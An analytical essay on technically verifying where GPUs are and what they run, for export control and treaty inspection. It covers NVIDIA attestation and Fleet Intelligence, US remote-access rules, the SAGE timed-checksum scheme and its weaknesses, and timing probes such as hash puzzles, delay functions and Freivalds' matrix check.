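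An H100's private attestation key should never leave the chip, so an attacker who reads the host's memory does not obtain it, and a remote verifier can still check the GPU's identity. However, the verifier can no longer rely on evidence about the virtual machine. Gu and colleagues point out that the virtual machine has full privileges to configure the GPU, and that compromising it also undermines the GPU's confidential mode. The GPU may therefore match its certificate even though the software controlling it is not what the verifier expects.

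Extracting a key from the GPU itself would be worse. Whoever held the key could sign reports in that GPU's name from anywhere, with any hashes, and the verifier would see nothing wrong until NVIDIA learned of the theft and revoked the certificate. Opening the chip package is likely to destroy the chip, but a prover with thousands of GPUs could sacrifice some. Each success would yield only one GPU's identity, whereas anyone who stole the key NVIDIA uses to certify new devices could create valid identities for any number of GPUs that don't exist.

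Enclosures that reveal tampering might deter such attempts, but then the verifier is relying on the enclosure as well as the signature.

### When the verifier does not trust NVIDIA

A matching hash shows that the GPU loaded the firmware NVIDIA published, but not what that firmware does. If NVIDIA published firmware with a hidden function, every GPU running it would pass the check.

Having another company check the report does not remove the dependence on NVIDIA. In one mode, Intel's service verifies the report with its own software, but it still gets the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. Intel can check that NVIDIA's signatures and hashes are consistent, but it has no independent list of the correct hashes.

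A suspicious state could keep its own copies of the reference values and compare them with those other countries receive. That would reveal firmware made for one target, but not a hidden function in the version everyone uses. The state could also record each GPU's certificate during an inspection and later accept only those devices, so that NVIDIA could not quietly add new identities. But NVIDIA burns the secrets into the GPUs, and if it kept copies, it could sign for GPUs already on the list. The state would have to trust NVIDIA's factory records and procedures, or find a way to audit them.

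Open-sourcing the firmware would help outsiders check what the code does, if they could compile it and get the same hash. They would still have to trust NVIDIA's boot ROM and the circuits beneath it.

### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA (2026) released Fleet Intelligence, a service for monitoring large numbers of GPUs that includes signed reports, to all customers in May 2026. The operator installs an agent, a small background program, on each server. The agent sends readings of use, temperature, power and faults to NVIDIA's cloud, where the operator can view them. NVIDIA built the agent partly from its attestation software and lists checking the integrity of GPU firmware among its uses.

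According to Converge Digest, Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100, a Hopper GPU, can sign a report, as Gu and colleagues' work shows, but Fleet Intelligence did not use that ability at launch. Anyone using the service to look for smuggled H100s would get only the ordinary readings, without signed reports.

A signature identifies a GPU but doesn't show where it is, so the tool needs other evidence of its location. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes software that combines readings from the GPU with network delay. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), Reuters reported in December 2025 that the time taken to communicate with NVIDIA's servers could indicate which country a chip was operating in. In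 principle, the signature establishes which GPU responded, and the delay limits how far away the responder can be.

At first, operators could decline to install the tool, so Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged it unlikely to do much against smuggling. In November 2026, NVIDIA reportedly began requiring it of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners. Even then, NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from every customer, according to Tom's Hardware.

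The wider requirement that NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026 applies to specialist GPU rental companies, or "neoclouds", outside the United States. NVIDIA said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Tavenner cites an estimate of smuggled chips that is over four times that number. The operators of the covered GPUs also agreed to install the software, so these are probably not the GPUs that most need finding.

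NVIDIA's statement describes a tool that "enables customers to verify the identity and location of their products" for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency. As described, the customer verifies the products, although the customer is the prover in an audit. NVIDIA also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA had not disclosed how it would enforce the requirement or what penalties would apply.

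### What US rules require

NVIDIA's requirement is company policy. The government's November rule on remote access deals mainly with who uses the chips. BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from avoiding export restrictions by renting computing power in third countries.

The rule measures computing power in "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's arithmetic speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide Chinese or other restricted companies with more than 12 million units. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is around 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil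 and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US-headquartered companies.

Suppliers are expected to keep records of how the foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before going ahead, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A company can meet these licensing, customer-check and record-keeping duties without getting a signed report from a GPU.

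The Chip Security Act would go further by directing the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. In early December 2026 it was not yet law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which still had to pass.

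Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and allows mechanisms based on software, firmware, hardware or physical security, including periodic on-site audits. Commerce could therefore choose audits and not require attestation at all. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections may give operators time to move chips before the auditors arrive.

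In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, later said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could implement chip tracking. Foster's account concerns only whether NVIDIA can build a tracking mechanism. It is harder to establish whether the mechanism would withstand an operator who tampers with it.

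### What Fleet Intelligence can show if the operator controls the agent

The agent runs on the host, so the prover can modify it in the cases that matter most to a regulator. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code, so anyone can see what the official version does, but a remote verifier cannot tell from the source which version the prover is running. To find out, the verifier would need evidence about the host's software from something the prover could not change.

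The different kinds of evidence do not suffer equally.

| Evidence | What the operator can change | What the verifier can still conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Use, temperature and power readings | The values | Nothing reliable |
| The site under which a server is enrolled | The declared site | What the operator declared |
| A signed report from the GPU | Whether and when it arrives | A GPU with this identity signed it, if its key is still secret |
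| Network delay, if the agent replies | Which machine runs the agent | The greatest possible distance to that machine |
| Network delay, if the GPU must sign the timed reply | Extra delay | The greatest possible distance to the GPU |

The second row refers to what NVIDIA calls compute zones, which are groups of servers enrolled at the same physical or cloud location. They help an honest operator find a faulty server, but a zone label is not independent evidence of a chip's location.

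The signed report is the most reliable evidence because the agent only relays it. This assumes that the verifier, whether NVIDIA or someone else, supplies the random number and checks the signature on its own computers. If the agent checks the signature and sends back "passed", the verifier has to trust the operator.

The last two rows differ in whether the GPU itself must sign the timed message. If the agent answers the message and the GPU's report arrives separately, the operator could keep the agent in an approved country and the GPU elsewhere. If the GPU has to sign the message, the signal must travel to the GPU and back, whatever route it takes, so a relay can only make the GPU seem farther away. But signing also takes time. If the verifier cannot separate 20 milliseconds of signing from the travel time, the possible distance grows by 3,000 km.

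Suppose a cloud company outside the US buys 500 Blackwell GPUs and secretly moves 100 of them to China. If those 100 stop reporting, NVIDIA can compare the missing identities with its sales records and send an inspector. The GPUs could have stopped reporting for an innocent reason, but this is still better than having no tool. If the company instead relays requests to the GPUs in China, all 500 reports will be valid, and the verifier would have to notice the extra delay or visit the site.

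Inspection visits can fail too. According to Exame, US prosecutors allege in a case brought in March 2026 that smugglers used replica servers to deceive inspectors. A replica without a genuine GPU could not produce its own signed report, so an inspector could disconnect the server from every network through which another machine might supply one, then request a report on the spot.

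## Timed checksums that test the code running on a GPU

A signed report proves nothing once someone has extracted the signing key, and some older GPUs cannot produce signed reports. Software-based attestation checks a machine's code without relying on a secret in the hardware. The verifier sends a fresh challenge, and the machine runs a program that uses it to compute a checksum over the program's own instructions. A checksum is a short number that changes if the underlying data changes. The verifier knows the correct answer and how long an unaltered machine needs to compute it. If someone has altered the program, the answer should be either wrong or late.

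### Why the answer has to be fast

A correct checksum is not enough to show that the GPU is running the original code, because the prover could run altered code and compute the checksum from a clean copy of the original. The deadline is meant to rule this out, since the extra work of doing so takes time.

Suppose the unaltered program repeats a loop of 100 instructions a million times, and hiding an alteration requires at least one more instruction in each pass. The altered program then takes about 1% longer, which a good clock can detect. But if the prover can do the same job in 98 instructions, it can add the extra one and still finish early. The unaltered program therefore has to be the fastest one possible, and it must use all of the machine's capacity while it runs.

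A successful test covers only the checksum program, which can then check and start the program the user wants to run. Researchers call the checksum program a dynamic root of trust because the chain of checks begins on a running machine instead of at power-on.

### SWATT and Pioneer

SWATT, a scheme from 2004, applied this idea to small embedded devices. As Ivanov and colleagues summarise it, SWATT computes a checksum by reading the device's memory in a pseudo-random order. Malicious code must check whether each read touches a location that has been changed, which slows the checksum down. SWATT covers the whole memory, so it takes too long on machines with a lot of memory.

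The following year, *Pioneer*, by Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, applied the method to an Intel Pentium 4 Xeon processor. Pioneer's checksum covers only a small verification program, which then checks and starts other code. The researchers used Pioneer to build a detector for rootkits, malicious software that hides inside an operating system.

*Pioneer and Virtualization*, a 2005 blog post, argued that VMware's existing hypervisor was enough to show that Pioneer was vulnerable, and that Pioneer's designers had dismissed the possibility on unfounded assumptions. Martignoni, Paleari and Bruschi, who proposed a later scheme of the same kind in *Conqueror*, also list hypervisors as a threat that Pioneer does not address, and note that researchers had found ways to defeat Pioneer. In an AI server, the prover controls the hypervisor and could use it to make the checksum read different code from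 the code that runs.

### SAGE on the A100

SAGE brought timed checksums to GPUs. Ivanov and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2022 and published a revised version in 2023. They built it for NVIDIA's A100, which is two generations older than Blackwell.

SAGE's verifier runs in an Intel SGX enclave on the GPU's own host. It reaches the GPU over PCIe with a delay of about half a microsecond, so network noise does not affect the timing. SAGE needs no secret in the GPU, but a regulator elsewhere would first have to attest the enclave. That attestation depends on a secret in the host's processor, which someone with physical access may be able to extract.

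The test has four stages.

1. The enclave reserves memory on the GPU and copies the verification program into it.
2. It sends a random challenge to each of the A100's 108 multiprocessors, the blocks of compute units that make up the chip, and starts timing.
3. Thousands of threads, or parallel sequences of instructions, each compute a checksum. The GPU combines these into one 32-bit number and returns it.
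4. The enclave compares the time with a threshold and recomputes the checksum to see whether the answer is correct.

Each thread runs the same loop. In every pass, it reads one word from the memory that holds the verification program, and the current checksum determines which word. The read takes 250 to 500 clock cycles. Meanwhile, the thread does a long series of shifts and additions in its registers, the GPU's fastest storage. It then adds the word to the checksum. In the full design, the thread also rewrites one of its own instructions according to the current checksum, then executes that instruction.

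| Feature of the loop | Tampering it should expose | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random challenge | Working out the answer in advance, or reusing an old one | Wrong answer |
| Reads in an unpredictable order | Changing part of the program and substituting clean words when the loop reads it | Late answer, because the altered code must inspect every read |
| Arithmetic steps whose order matters | Rearranging the steps to save time | Wrong answer |
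| Every multiprocessor and register in use | Running another program during the test | Late answer |
| Reading address and self-modifying instruction both feed the checksum | Running an altered copy while the checksum reads the original | Late answer, because both copies need constant changes |

To occupy the whole chip, SAGE runs 2,048 threads on each multiprocessor and gives each thread 32 registers, which uses all 65,536 of the multiprocessor's registers. A competing program would have to move data to slower memory, where an access takes about 30 cycles instead of four.

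The design also makes the running time predictable. The A100 runs threads in groups of 32, called warps. Each multiprocessor holds 64 warps and can issue one instruction for each of four warps per cycle. A loop of 428 instructions therefore takes 428 × 64/4 = 6,848 cycles, and 100,000 passes take about 685 million cycles. At the A100's top clock speed of 1.41 GHz, that is 0.486 seconds.

NVIDIA publishes little about the A100's native instructions, so the researchers had to decode them from sample programs and write their own tool to generate them. Their version of the checksum ran about 230% faster than the one NVIDIA's optimising assembler produced. If SAGE had relied on NVIDIA's assembler, a prover with faster code would have had ample time to hide changes.

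### From a correct checksum to a protected program

After a successful test, the enclave and the GPU still need a way to authenticate each other's messages, because the host carries all of them. SAGE uses the checksum as a secret for this purpose. For a short time, only the GPU should have the checksum, so the GPU can use it to authenticate its first message in a key exchange. The exchange produces a longer-lasting key that protects later commands, programs and data.

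A proof in Tamarin, a formal proof tool, confirmed that the resulting key stays secret, assuming that the checksum is a short-lived secret. That assumption would fail if a faster helper could compute the checksum first.

The verification program next computes a hash of the user's program and starts that program directly, so the host has no chance to substitute other code. In the published version, users must write programs that occupy the whole GPU, because an adversary could use any capacity left over. The checksum must run again before each new program, and it cannot detect tampering that begins after it has finished.

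SAGE adds less than 5% to the running time of GPU programs that take more than about 14 milliseconds. However, the researchers demonstrated it on a very small neural network with two main layers. They say that supporting libraries that divide work between CPU and GPU, such as TensorFlow, is an open problem. Training a large AI model depends on such libraries, so a treaty inspector could not use SAGE as it stands.

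### A margin of about two milliseconds

To set the threshold, Ivanov and colleagues timed 100 honest runs of the 428-instruction loop, each with 100,000 passes. The runs averaged 0.4941 seconds, or 99% of the GPU's peak performance by their measure, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. They chose a threshold 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or 0.4964 seconds, which an honest GPU should exceed about 0.5% of the time.

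Adding one instruction that does nothing raised the average run time to 0.4977 seconds. The fastest of these runs took 0.4966 seconds, 0.2 milliseconds over the threshold.

The researchers' data supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that nobody can add even one instruction without detection. If none of 100 altered runs passes, the true pass rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. In a data centre with 1,000 honest GPUs, about five would fail each round by chance and have to repeat the test. The same rule would give an altered GPU a second attempt, which would raise its chance of passing.

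More passes through the loop would separate honest and altered runs more clearly, but checking would take longer because the host's processor has to repeat the GPU's work to find the correct answer. That repeat took 102 seconds on the Intel processor in the experiments and 21.6 seconds on an AMD one. The enclave can judge the timing immediately, but the preprint by Ivanov and colleagues says that confidential data must wait until the enclave has validated the checksum.

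The researchers acted as the adversary in this experiment. Their idle instruction was a good test of the clock's sensitivity, but they did not try to conceal working code.

### The defence missing from the timed run

The loop in the timing experiment did not include the self-modifying instruction. SAGE needs that instruction to detect a prover who runs an altered copy of the program while the checksum reads the original.

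When a program rewrites an instruction, the GPU may keep using the old version from its instruction cache, a small store of recently used instructions. The A100 has no command to clear this cache, so the researchers had to fill it with other instructions. They expanded the loop from 428 to 8,342 instructions, more than the 128 KB cache can hold. The GPU then spent much of its time waiting for instructions, and performance fell to 75% of peak.

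This leaves a quarter of the GPU's peak capacity unused, but the design depends on leaving none. A change is also harder to detect in a longer loop. One added instruction lengthens a loop of 428 instructions by about 0.23%, but a loop of 8,342 by only 0.012%. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that the large loop limits the delay an adversary's instructions would cause.

Placing a second loop inside the first brought performance back to 100%. But a run then took 12.4 seconds on the GPU, and the Intel processor needed 2,337 seconds (about 39 minutes) to check it. The SAGE paper describes this as too slow to be practical, so no practical version of SAGE combined the measured sensitivity to one instruction with the defence against altered copies.

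NVIDIA could probably fix this by adding an instruction to clear the cache. The researchers believe this would need little or no change to the GPU's design, because a similar instruction already exists for data.

### Words that the loop may never read

Random reads can miss part of the program. If a thread makes *n* random reads from a memory of *m* words, the chance that it never reads a particular word is

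(1 − 1/*m*)ⁿ

Both versions of the SAGE paper use this formula with 524,288 words and call the result negligible, although the two results differ by a factor of ten.

| Version | Number of reads | Probability stated | Probability from the formula |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Preprint, according to its text | 100,000 | 0.082 | 0.83 |
| Preprint, according to its formula | 1,000,000 | 0.082 | 0.15 |
| Published version | 2,500,000 | 0.0085 | 0.0085 |

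The preprint's figure of 0.082, about one in twelve, is not negligible and does not match either number of reads. The published figure, about one in 118, is correct for 2,500,000 reads, but the timed experiment used only 100,000 passes. If both times grow in proportion to the number of passes, a run with 2,500,000 would take about 12 seconds on the GPU, and the Intel processor would need more than 40 minutes to check it.

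The formula may also make SAGE look weaker than it is, because it counts only one series of reads. The GPU's threads work in 216 blocks and start from different random values. If each block made just one independent series of 100,000 reads, the chance that every block missed a given word would be about one in 10¹⁸. A verifier would want to know how independent the reads are before relying on either figure.

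### No proof that the loop is the fastest

A checksum that runs at the GPU's peak performance could still be made faster if the same result can be computed with fewer instructions. The preprint is therefore wrong to conclude from peak performance that nobody could make the checksum faster.

The published version is more cautious and allows for shortcuts in some long series of shifts. It uses unpredictable memory reads to break the series into shorter pieces, with the aim of making any shortcut take more time than it saves. For a guarantee, it cites a 2019 proof by Gligor and Woo of the minimum time and memory needed for a different kind of checksum, based on polynomials. Nobody had yet adapted those results to GPUs when SAGE appeared.

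*TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* later implemented Gligor and Woo's approach on a small ARM computer. The prototype scans 192 KB of fast memory 500 times in about ten seconds. Hidden code does not fit in this memory alongside the data under test, so it has to move in and out of slower memory, and the delays add up. In tests, the prototype detected a single added instruction almost every time. But the test conditions were unlike remote verification of a data-centre GPU, because the verifier had physical possession of the device and the prototype shut down all but one of the processor cores.

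### What SAGE has to trust

The preprint's trusted computing base includes the CPU and GPU hardware, the SGX enclave, the GPU driver and the CUDA runtime library. The 2023 slides by Ivanov and colleagues also list the driver and runtime. The published paper explicitly adds GPU firmware and no longer names the driver, but it still relies on CUDA's guarantee that the host cannot read certain GPU memory.

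This weakens the claim that SAGE works on a host that an adversary controls, because an adversary who replaces the driver may also defeat the guarantee about GPU memory. The preprint suggests moving an open-source driver into the enclave, but leaves this for future work.

The two versions also assume different adversaries. In the preprint, the adversary has physical access to the server but cannot attack the chip. The published version is meant to stop remote attackers who can change software. It says the verifier can reasonably know the hardware configuration when the user or a trusted cloud provider manages the machine. That assumption is sensible for a company worried about intruders, but not for a regulator or treaty inspector.

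The enclave also has to measure time reliably. If the host could slow the clock that the enclave reads, a late answer would appear to arrive on time.

### A clock that runs 1% faster than expected

The threshold of 0.4964 seconds is only 0.47% above the average time of an honest run, so a small error in the verifier's assumed clock speed can shift the expected time by more than that margin.

If the GPU's clock runs 1% faster than the verifier believes, a difference of about 14 MHz on an A100, all running times fall by about 1%.

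| Program | Average time at the assumed speed | Average time at 1% above it | Result against the 0.4964 s threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Original | 0.4941 s | 0.4892 s | Passes at both speeds |
| With one added instruction | 0.4977 s | 0.4928 s | Fails at the assumed speed, passes at the higher one |

At the higher clock speed, the altered program finishes sooner than the verifier expects an honest one to finish. The verifier cannot detect this from the time alone, which depends on both the number of clock cycles and the clock speed. A faster clock can make up for the extra work.

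The error can also make an honest operator fail the test. If the clock runs 1% slower than expected, perhaps because the GPU is hot, the original program takes 0.4991 seconds, which is too long.

The published SAGE paper says that software cannot alter the hardware configuration. That is true of the number of cores, but software routinely changes a GPU's clock speed. Firmware on the GPU manages the clock, so a verifier who relies on the driver's reading of the clock speed has to trust both the driver and the firmware. SAGE therefore cannot show that the firmware is trustworthy, because the test already depends on the firmware.

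A verifier could avoid relying on the reported speed by setting the threshold for the fastest clock the GPU can reach. A slower clock would then give the prover no advantage. But an honest prover's GPU would have to run at top speed during the test, and would fail if it slowed down to stay cool. The verifier would also need to be sure of the GPU's true maximum clock speed, which may depend on limits in the firmware.

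*TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* recommends locking the clock from outside the processor, with dedicated circuitry or a physical switch on the board. It also warns that a hidden device that manipulates the clock could defeat the test, and calls for open hardware designs that outsiders can audit. A treaty could require such measures in future servers, but they would not help with the GPUs already in data centres.

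### Combining a checksum with a signed report

Ivanov and colleagues suggest combining SAGE with the signed reports of Hopper GPUs, and say the guarantees hold as long as either method is secure.

A timed checksum could plausibly back up a signed report if someone steals a GPU's signing key, because the key does not help a machine compute a checksum any faster. But an attacker who controls the firmware might be able to falsify both the signed report and the clock speed, so the two methods could fail together. A signed report also covers firmware and settings, while SAGE covers the program on the compute units, so if one method fails, the other may not prove the same thing.

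### Later work on newer GPUs

The 2024 survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* describes SAGE as a complement to hardware protection. As of March 2025, Ivanov and colleagues had not updated their public code since June 2023. Related research now mostly addresses other questions.

In *WarpGuard* (2026), Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, say that SAGE verifies code only when the GPU loads it. To address this limitation, their system records the path each warp takes through a GPU program and compares it with the paths the program permits. It also checks that the CPU starts the right program with the right settings. In their tests on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices, it detected the attacks they tried.

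WarpGuard works only if the operating system, the driver, the CUDA software and the program that collects the measurements can be trusted. It could help an honest operator discover that an intruder has hijacked a GPU program, but it cannot replace SAGE on an untrusted host, because a dishonest operator controls all of that software.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses timing on a consumer Blackwell card to identify the device and test claims about its location. It does not check which code the card is running.

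The H100 experiments by Monfared and colleagues come closer to SAGE, but a GPU could pass their timed challenges with any program that computes the right answers. The challenges therefore provide evidence about the use of the hardware but almost none about which code is running.

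## Compute and memory challenges as evidence of GPU use

If a GPU runs a language model while it works on a challenge, the two jobs compete for the same hardware and the challenge takes longer to answer. Monfared and colleagues built four challenges, or probes, to test how detectable this delay is. Each probe loads a different part of the GPU, so a delay suggests what kind of work was competing with it.

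The two relevant kinds of arithmetic circuit are CUDA cores, which do general calculations, and tensor cores, which only multiply small blocks of matrices but do it very fast. The researchers used an H100 and a T4, a much smaller data-centre GPU from 2018 with 16 GB of memory.

| Probe | Task | Part of the GPU it loads | Tested on | Result with no language model running | Result with a language model running |
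|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Find an input whose hash is below a target | CUDA cores and memory | T4 | 19.0 s on average | 33.3 s and 51.6 s |
| Delay function | Square a large number over and over | CUDA cores | T4 | Tightly clustered times | Slower, but not in order of model size |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply random matrices until a hash of the product is below a target | Tensor cores | H100 | 2.26 s on average | 3.0 s to 4.7 s |
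| Residency test | Hash scattered pieces of stored data | Memory, and the bus if the data has moved | H100 | Fast while the data is in GPU memory | Over 350 ms slower if the data is in host memory |

### Hash puzzles

The verifier sends a fresh random number, called a salt. The GPU has to find an input *x* for which

H(salt ‖ *x*) < target

where H is a hash function whose output the GPU treats as a number. Nobody knows a better method than trial and error, so thousands of threads try different inputs at once. The verifier checks the winning input by hashing it once. Halving the target doubles the expected work.

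Bitcoin uses the same kind of puzzle, but Monfared and colleagues chose a different hash function, Argon2id, which is designed to use a lot of memory. Each attempt needs 1 MiB of working space, so the puzzle puts load on the GPU's memory as well as its CUDA cores.

On the T4, a puzzle took 19.0 seconds on average with nothing else running. The average rose to 33.3 seconds with TinyLlama, a small language model that occupied about 2 GB, and to 51.6 seconds with Qwen2.5-7B, which occupied about 9 GB. The solving rate therefore fell by 43% with TinyLlama and 63% with Qwen2.5-7B. Each average comes from 300 puzzles.

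The paper gives two different difficulties for these puzzles. The results use 2¹³, meaning that one attempt in 8,192 succeeds, which implies about 430 attempts per second. The parameter list gives 2²⁴, which would require about 880,000 attempts per second. Just filling the working space that often would take nearly three times the T4's memory bandwidth, so the lower difficulty is almost certainly the right one for these results.

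### How many puzzles it takes to detect a model

Luck has a large effect on how long a single puzzle takes. If the GPU makes R attempts per second and each succeeds with probability *p*, the solving rate is λ = R*p*, and the chance that a puzzle takes longer than *t* seconds is e^(−λ*t*). Solving times therefore follow an exponential distribution, which is memoryless, so a GPU that has searched for a minute without success has the same expected time remaining as when it started.

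A T4 takes an average of 19.0 seconds to solve a puzzle with no model running and 33.3 seconds while running TinyLlama, but the two distributions overlap heavily. The T4 takes longer than 33.3 seconds on 17% of puzzles with no model running, and less than 19.0 seconds on 43% of them while running TinyLlama.

Averaging over many puzzles separates the two cases. The average of *n* exponential times has a standard deviation equal to the mean divided by √*n*. Suppose the verifier wants a threshold that an idle GPU exceeds only 1% of the time, and that a GPU running TinyLlama stays under only 1% of the time. With the usual normal approximation, the threshold has to satisfy

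19.0 × (1 + 2.33/√*n*) = 33.3 × (1 − 2.33/√*n*)

This gives *n* ≈ 73 (about 70 using the exact distribution) and a threshold of about 24.2 seconds. At 19.0 seconds each, 73 puzzles take 23 minutes, or about 40 minutes with TinyLlama running. The same calculation for the other averages shows how much the answer depends on the size of the slowdown.

| Averages to tell apart | Puzzles needed | Time with no model running |
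|---|---:|---:|
| T4 hash puzzles, 19.0 s and 33.3 s | 73 | 23 minutes |
| T4 hash puzzles, 19.0 s and 51.6 s | 26 | 8 minutes |
| H100 matrix puzzles, 2.26 s and 3.0 s | 274 | 10 minutes |
| H100 matrix puzzles, 2.26 s and 4.7 s | 45 | Under 2 minutes |

Monfared and colleagues suggest using at least about 20 puzzles, which is too few for a small model. Their appendix gives the following test. The verifier accepts if the total time S for *n* puzzles satisfies

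S ≤ χ²(2*n*, 1 − α) / 2λ_min + *n*t₀

where λ_min is the lowest acceptable solving rate, α is the accepted rate of false alarms and t₀ allows for network delay on each puzzle. With 20 puzzles, a 1% false-alarm rate and λ_min equal to one puzzle per 19.0 seconds, the limit is 605 seconds before the network allowance. A GPU running TinyLlama would still pass about 36% of the time. With 73 puzzles it would pass less than 1% of the time.

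The paper's main text gives a simpler rule, which accepts if the average time is at most 1/λ_min. An honest GPU solving puzzles at exactly the minimum rate would fail that test almost half the time, so the appendix's rule is the one to use.

Easier puzzles would shorten the test, because the number needed depends only on the ratio between the two averages. If the puzzles were eight times easier, 73 would take about three minutes. This works until network delay, or the time for a single attempt, becomes a sizeable part of each measurement.

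All these figures assume that the verifier knows the correct average for an idle GPU, which varies in practice. Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, studied Pearl, a cryptocurrency whose participants earn coins by solving matrix puzzles. Basu tried to identify the GPUs in 8,012 participating machines from their speed, and warns that heat, driver versions and other jobs affect it. For example, an RTX 4090 with its clock turned down looks the same as an RTX 5080. Similarly, a verifier who sees a T4 average 24 seconds can't tell whether the cause is a hidden model or a blocked fan.

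### Sequential delay functions

A delay function replaces the random search with a long calculation that has a fixed number of steps. The verifier supplies a starting number *g*, and the GPU squares it T times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number N:

*y* = *g*^(2^T) mod N

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processors do not shorten the chain. N is the product of two large primes that the prover must not know, because anyone who knew them could skip most of the squarings.

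The verifier does not have to repeat the calculation. Monfared and colleagues use a proof system that Benjamin Wesolowski devised. A hash of the inputs determines a prime number *q*. The prover divides the exponent 2^T by *q*, raises *g* to the power of the quotient, and sends the result, π, along with *y*. The verifier works out the remainder *r* and checks that

π^*q* × *g*^*r* = *y* (mod N)

For instance, if T were 10, the exponent would be 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by *q* = 7 gives a quotient of 146 and a remainder of 2. The prover sends *g*¹⁴⁶, and the verifier checks that (*g*¹⁴⁶)⁷ × *g*² equals *g*¹⁰²⁴. In the experiment with language models, T was 2²⁰, so each chain had about a million squarings. The verifier needs only a few short calculations to check a chain of that length.

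One chain would leave most of a GPU idle, so the verifier sends a batch of chains and the prover runs them side by side. The verifier can combine all the proofs and check them together. As the researchers added chains, the GPU's total output rose quickly and then levelled off, and further chains only made the batch take longer. The verifier has to send enough chains to reach that point, because with a smaller batch another program could use the idle cores without slowing the chains much.

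The times vary far less than those of hash puzzles and grow almost in proportion to T, so a verifier needs fewer repetitions to detect a given slowdown.

The slowdown is hard to interpret. Monfared and colleagues ran the chains on a T4 alongside TinyLlama, Qwen2.5-7B and a 16-bit version of Llama 2 that occupied about 12 GB, and the delays did not rise with model size. They explain that the squarings run on CUDA cores, whereas language models divide their work between CUDA cores and tensor cores in different proportions, depending partly on the software. A large model that works mostly on tensor cores can therefore delay the chains less than a smaller one that relies on CUDA cores.

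This explanation fits how the hardware works, although the researchers do not report how heavily each model used each kind of core. They also give the number of chains as 128 in one place and 256 in another. If the explanation is right, a verifier cannot estimate a model's size from this probe. The probe may also be least sensitive to the work most relevant to a treaty, since training a large model depends mainly on tensor cores.

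### Matrix puzzles

Monfared and colleagues cite studies finding that matrix multiplication accounts for over 90% of the arithmetic in large language models, so their third probe is a puzzle that runs on the tensor cores.

1. The verifier sends a seed. The GPU hashes it and expands the result into two pseudo-random matrices, A and B.
2. The tensor cores compute the product C = AB.
3. The GPU hashes C together with the seed. If the hash is below the target, the prover has a solution. If not, the GPU hashes its way to the next pair of matrices and tries again.

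The solving times are again exponentially distributed, because the number of attempts is random. With matrices of 32,768 rows and columns, an H100 took 2.26 seconds on average. Running a language model alongside the puzzle raised the average to between 3.0 and 4.7 seconds, with larger models causing longer delays. The puzzle is more useful than the delay function for a verifier interested in AI work, because the puzzle and the model compete for the same circuits.

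To convert these times into an amount of computing, a verifier has to know how many products the GPU computed, and the paper's account of this is inconsistent. The appendix defines a puzzle of difficulty *d* as taking 2^*d* products on average. The experiment with language models used a difficulty of 10, which would mean 1,024 products of about 70 trillion operations each. To finish in 2.26 seconds, the H100 would have had to perform about 32,000 trillion operations per second, but its export-control rating of 15,800 units corresponds to a peak of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If "10" meant ten products on average, the speed would be a plausible 310 trillion operations per second.

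The answer is also large. With 32-bit entries, C takes up 4.3 GB, and sending it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 3.4 seconds, longer than solving the puzzle. The prover could instead send a short hash of C first, so that the verifier can stop timing when the hash arrives, and send the full matrix afterwards.

### Freivalds' check

The verifier could check C by multiplying A and B again, but it would then need as much computing power as the prover. Rusins Freivalds published a much cheaper method in 1977. The verifier picks a random vector *r* of zeros and ones and compares

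A(B*r*) with C*r*

If C is the correct product, the two sides are equal for every *r*. If any entry of C is wrong, they differ for at least half of the possible vectors.

Take

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8]

where a semicolon separates the rows. The correct product is [19 22; 43 50]. Suppose the prover returns [19 22; 43 51], with one wrong entry. If *r* is (0, 1), the left side is (22, 50) and the right side is (22, 51), so the verifier detects the error. The vector (1, 1) also exposes it. But (1, 0) and (0, 0) do not, because neither one touches the second column, where the error is. A random choice among the four therefore catches this error half the time.

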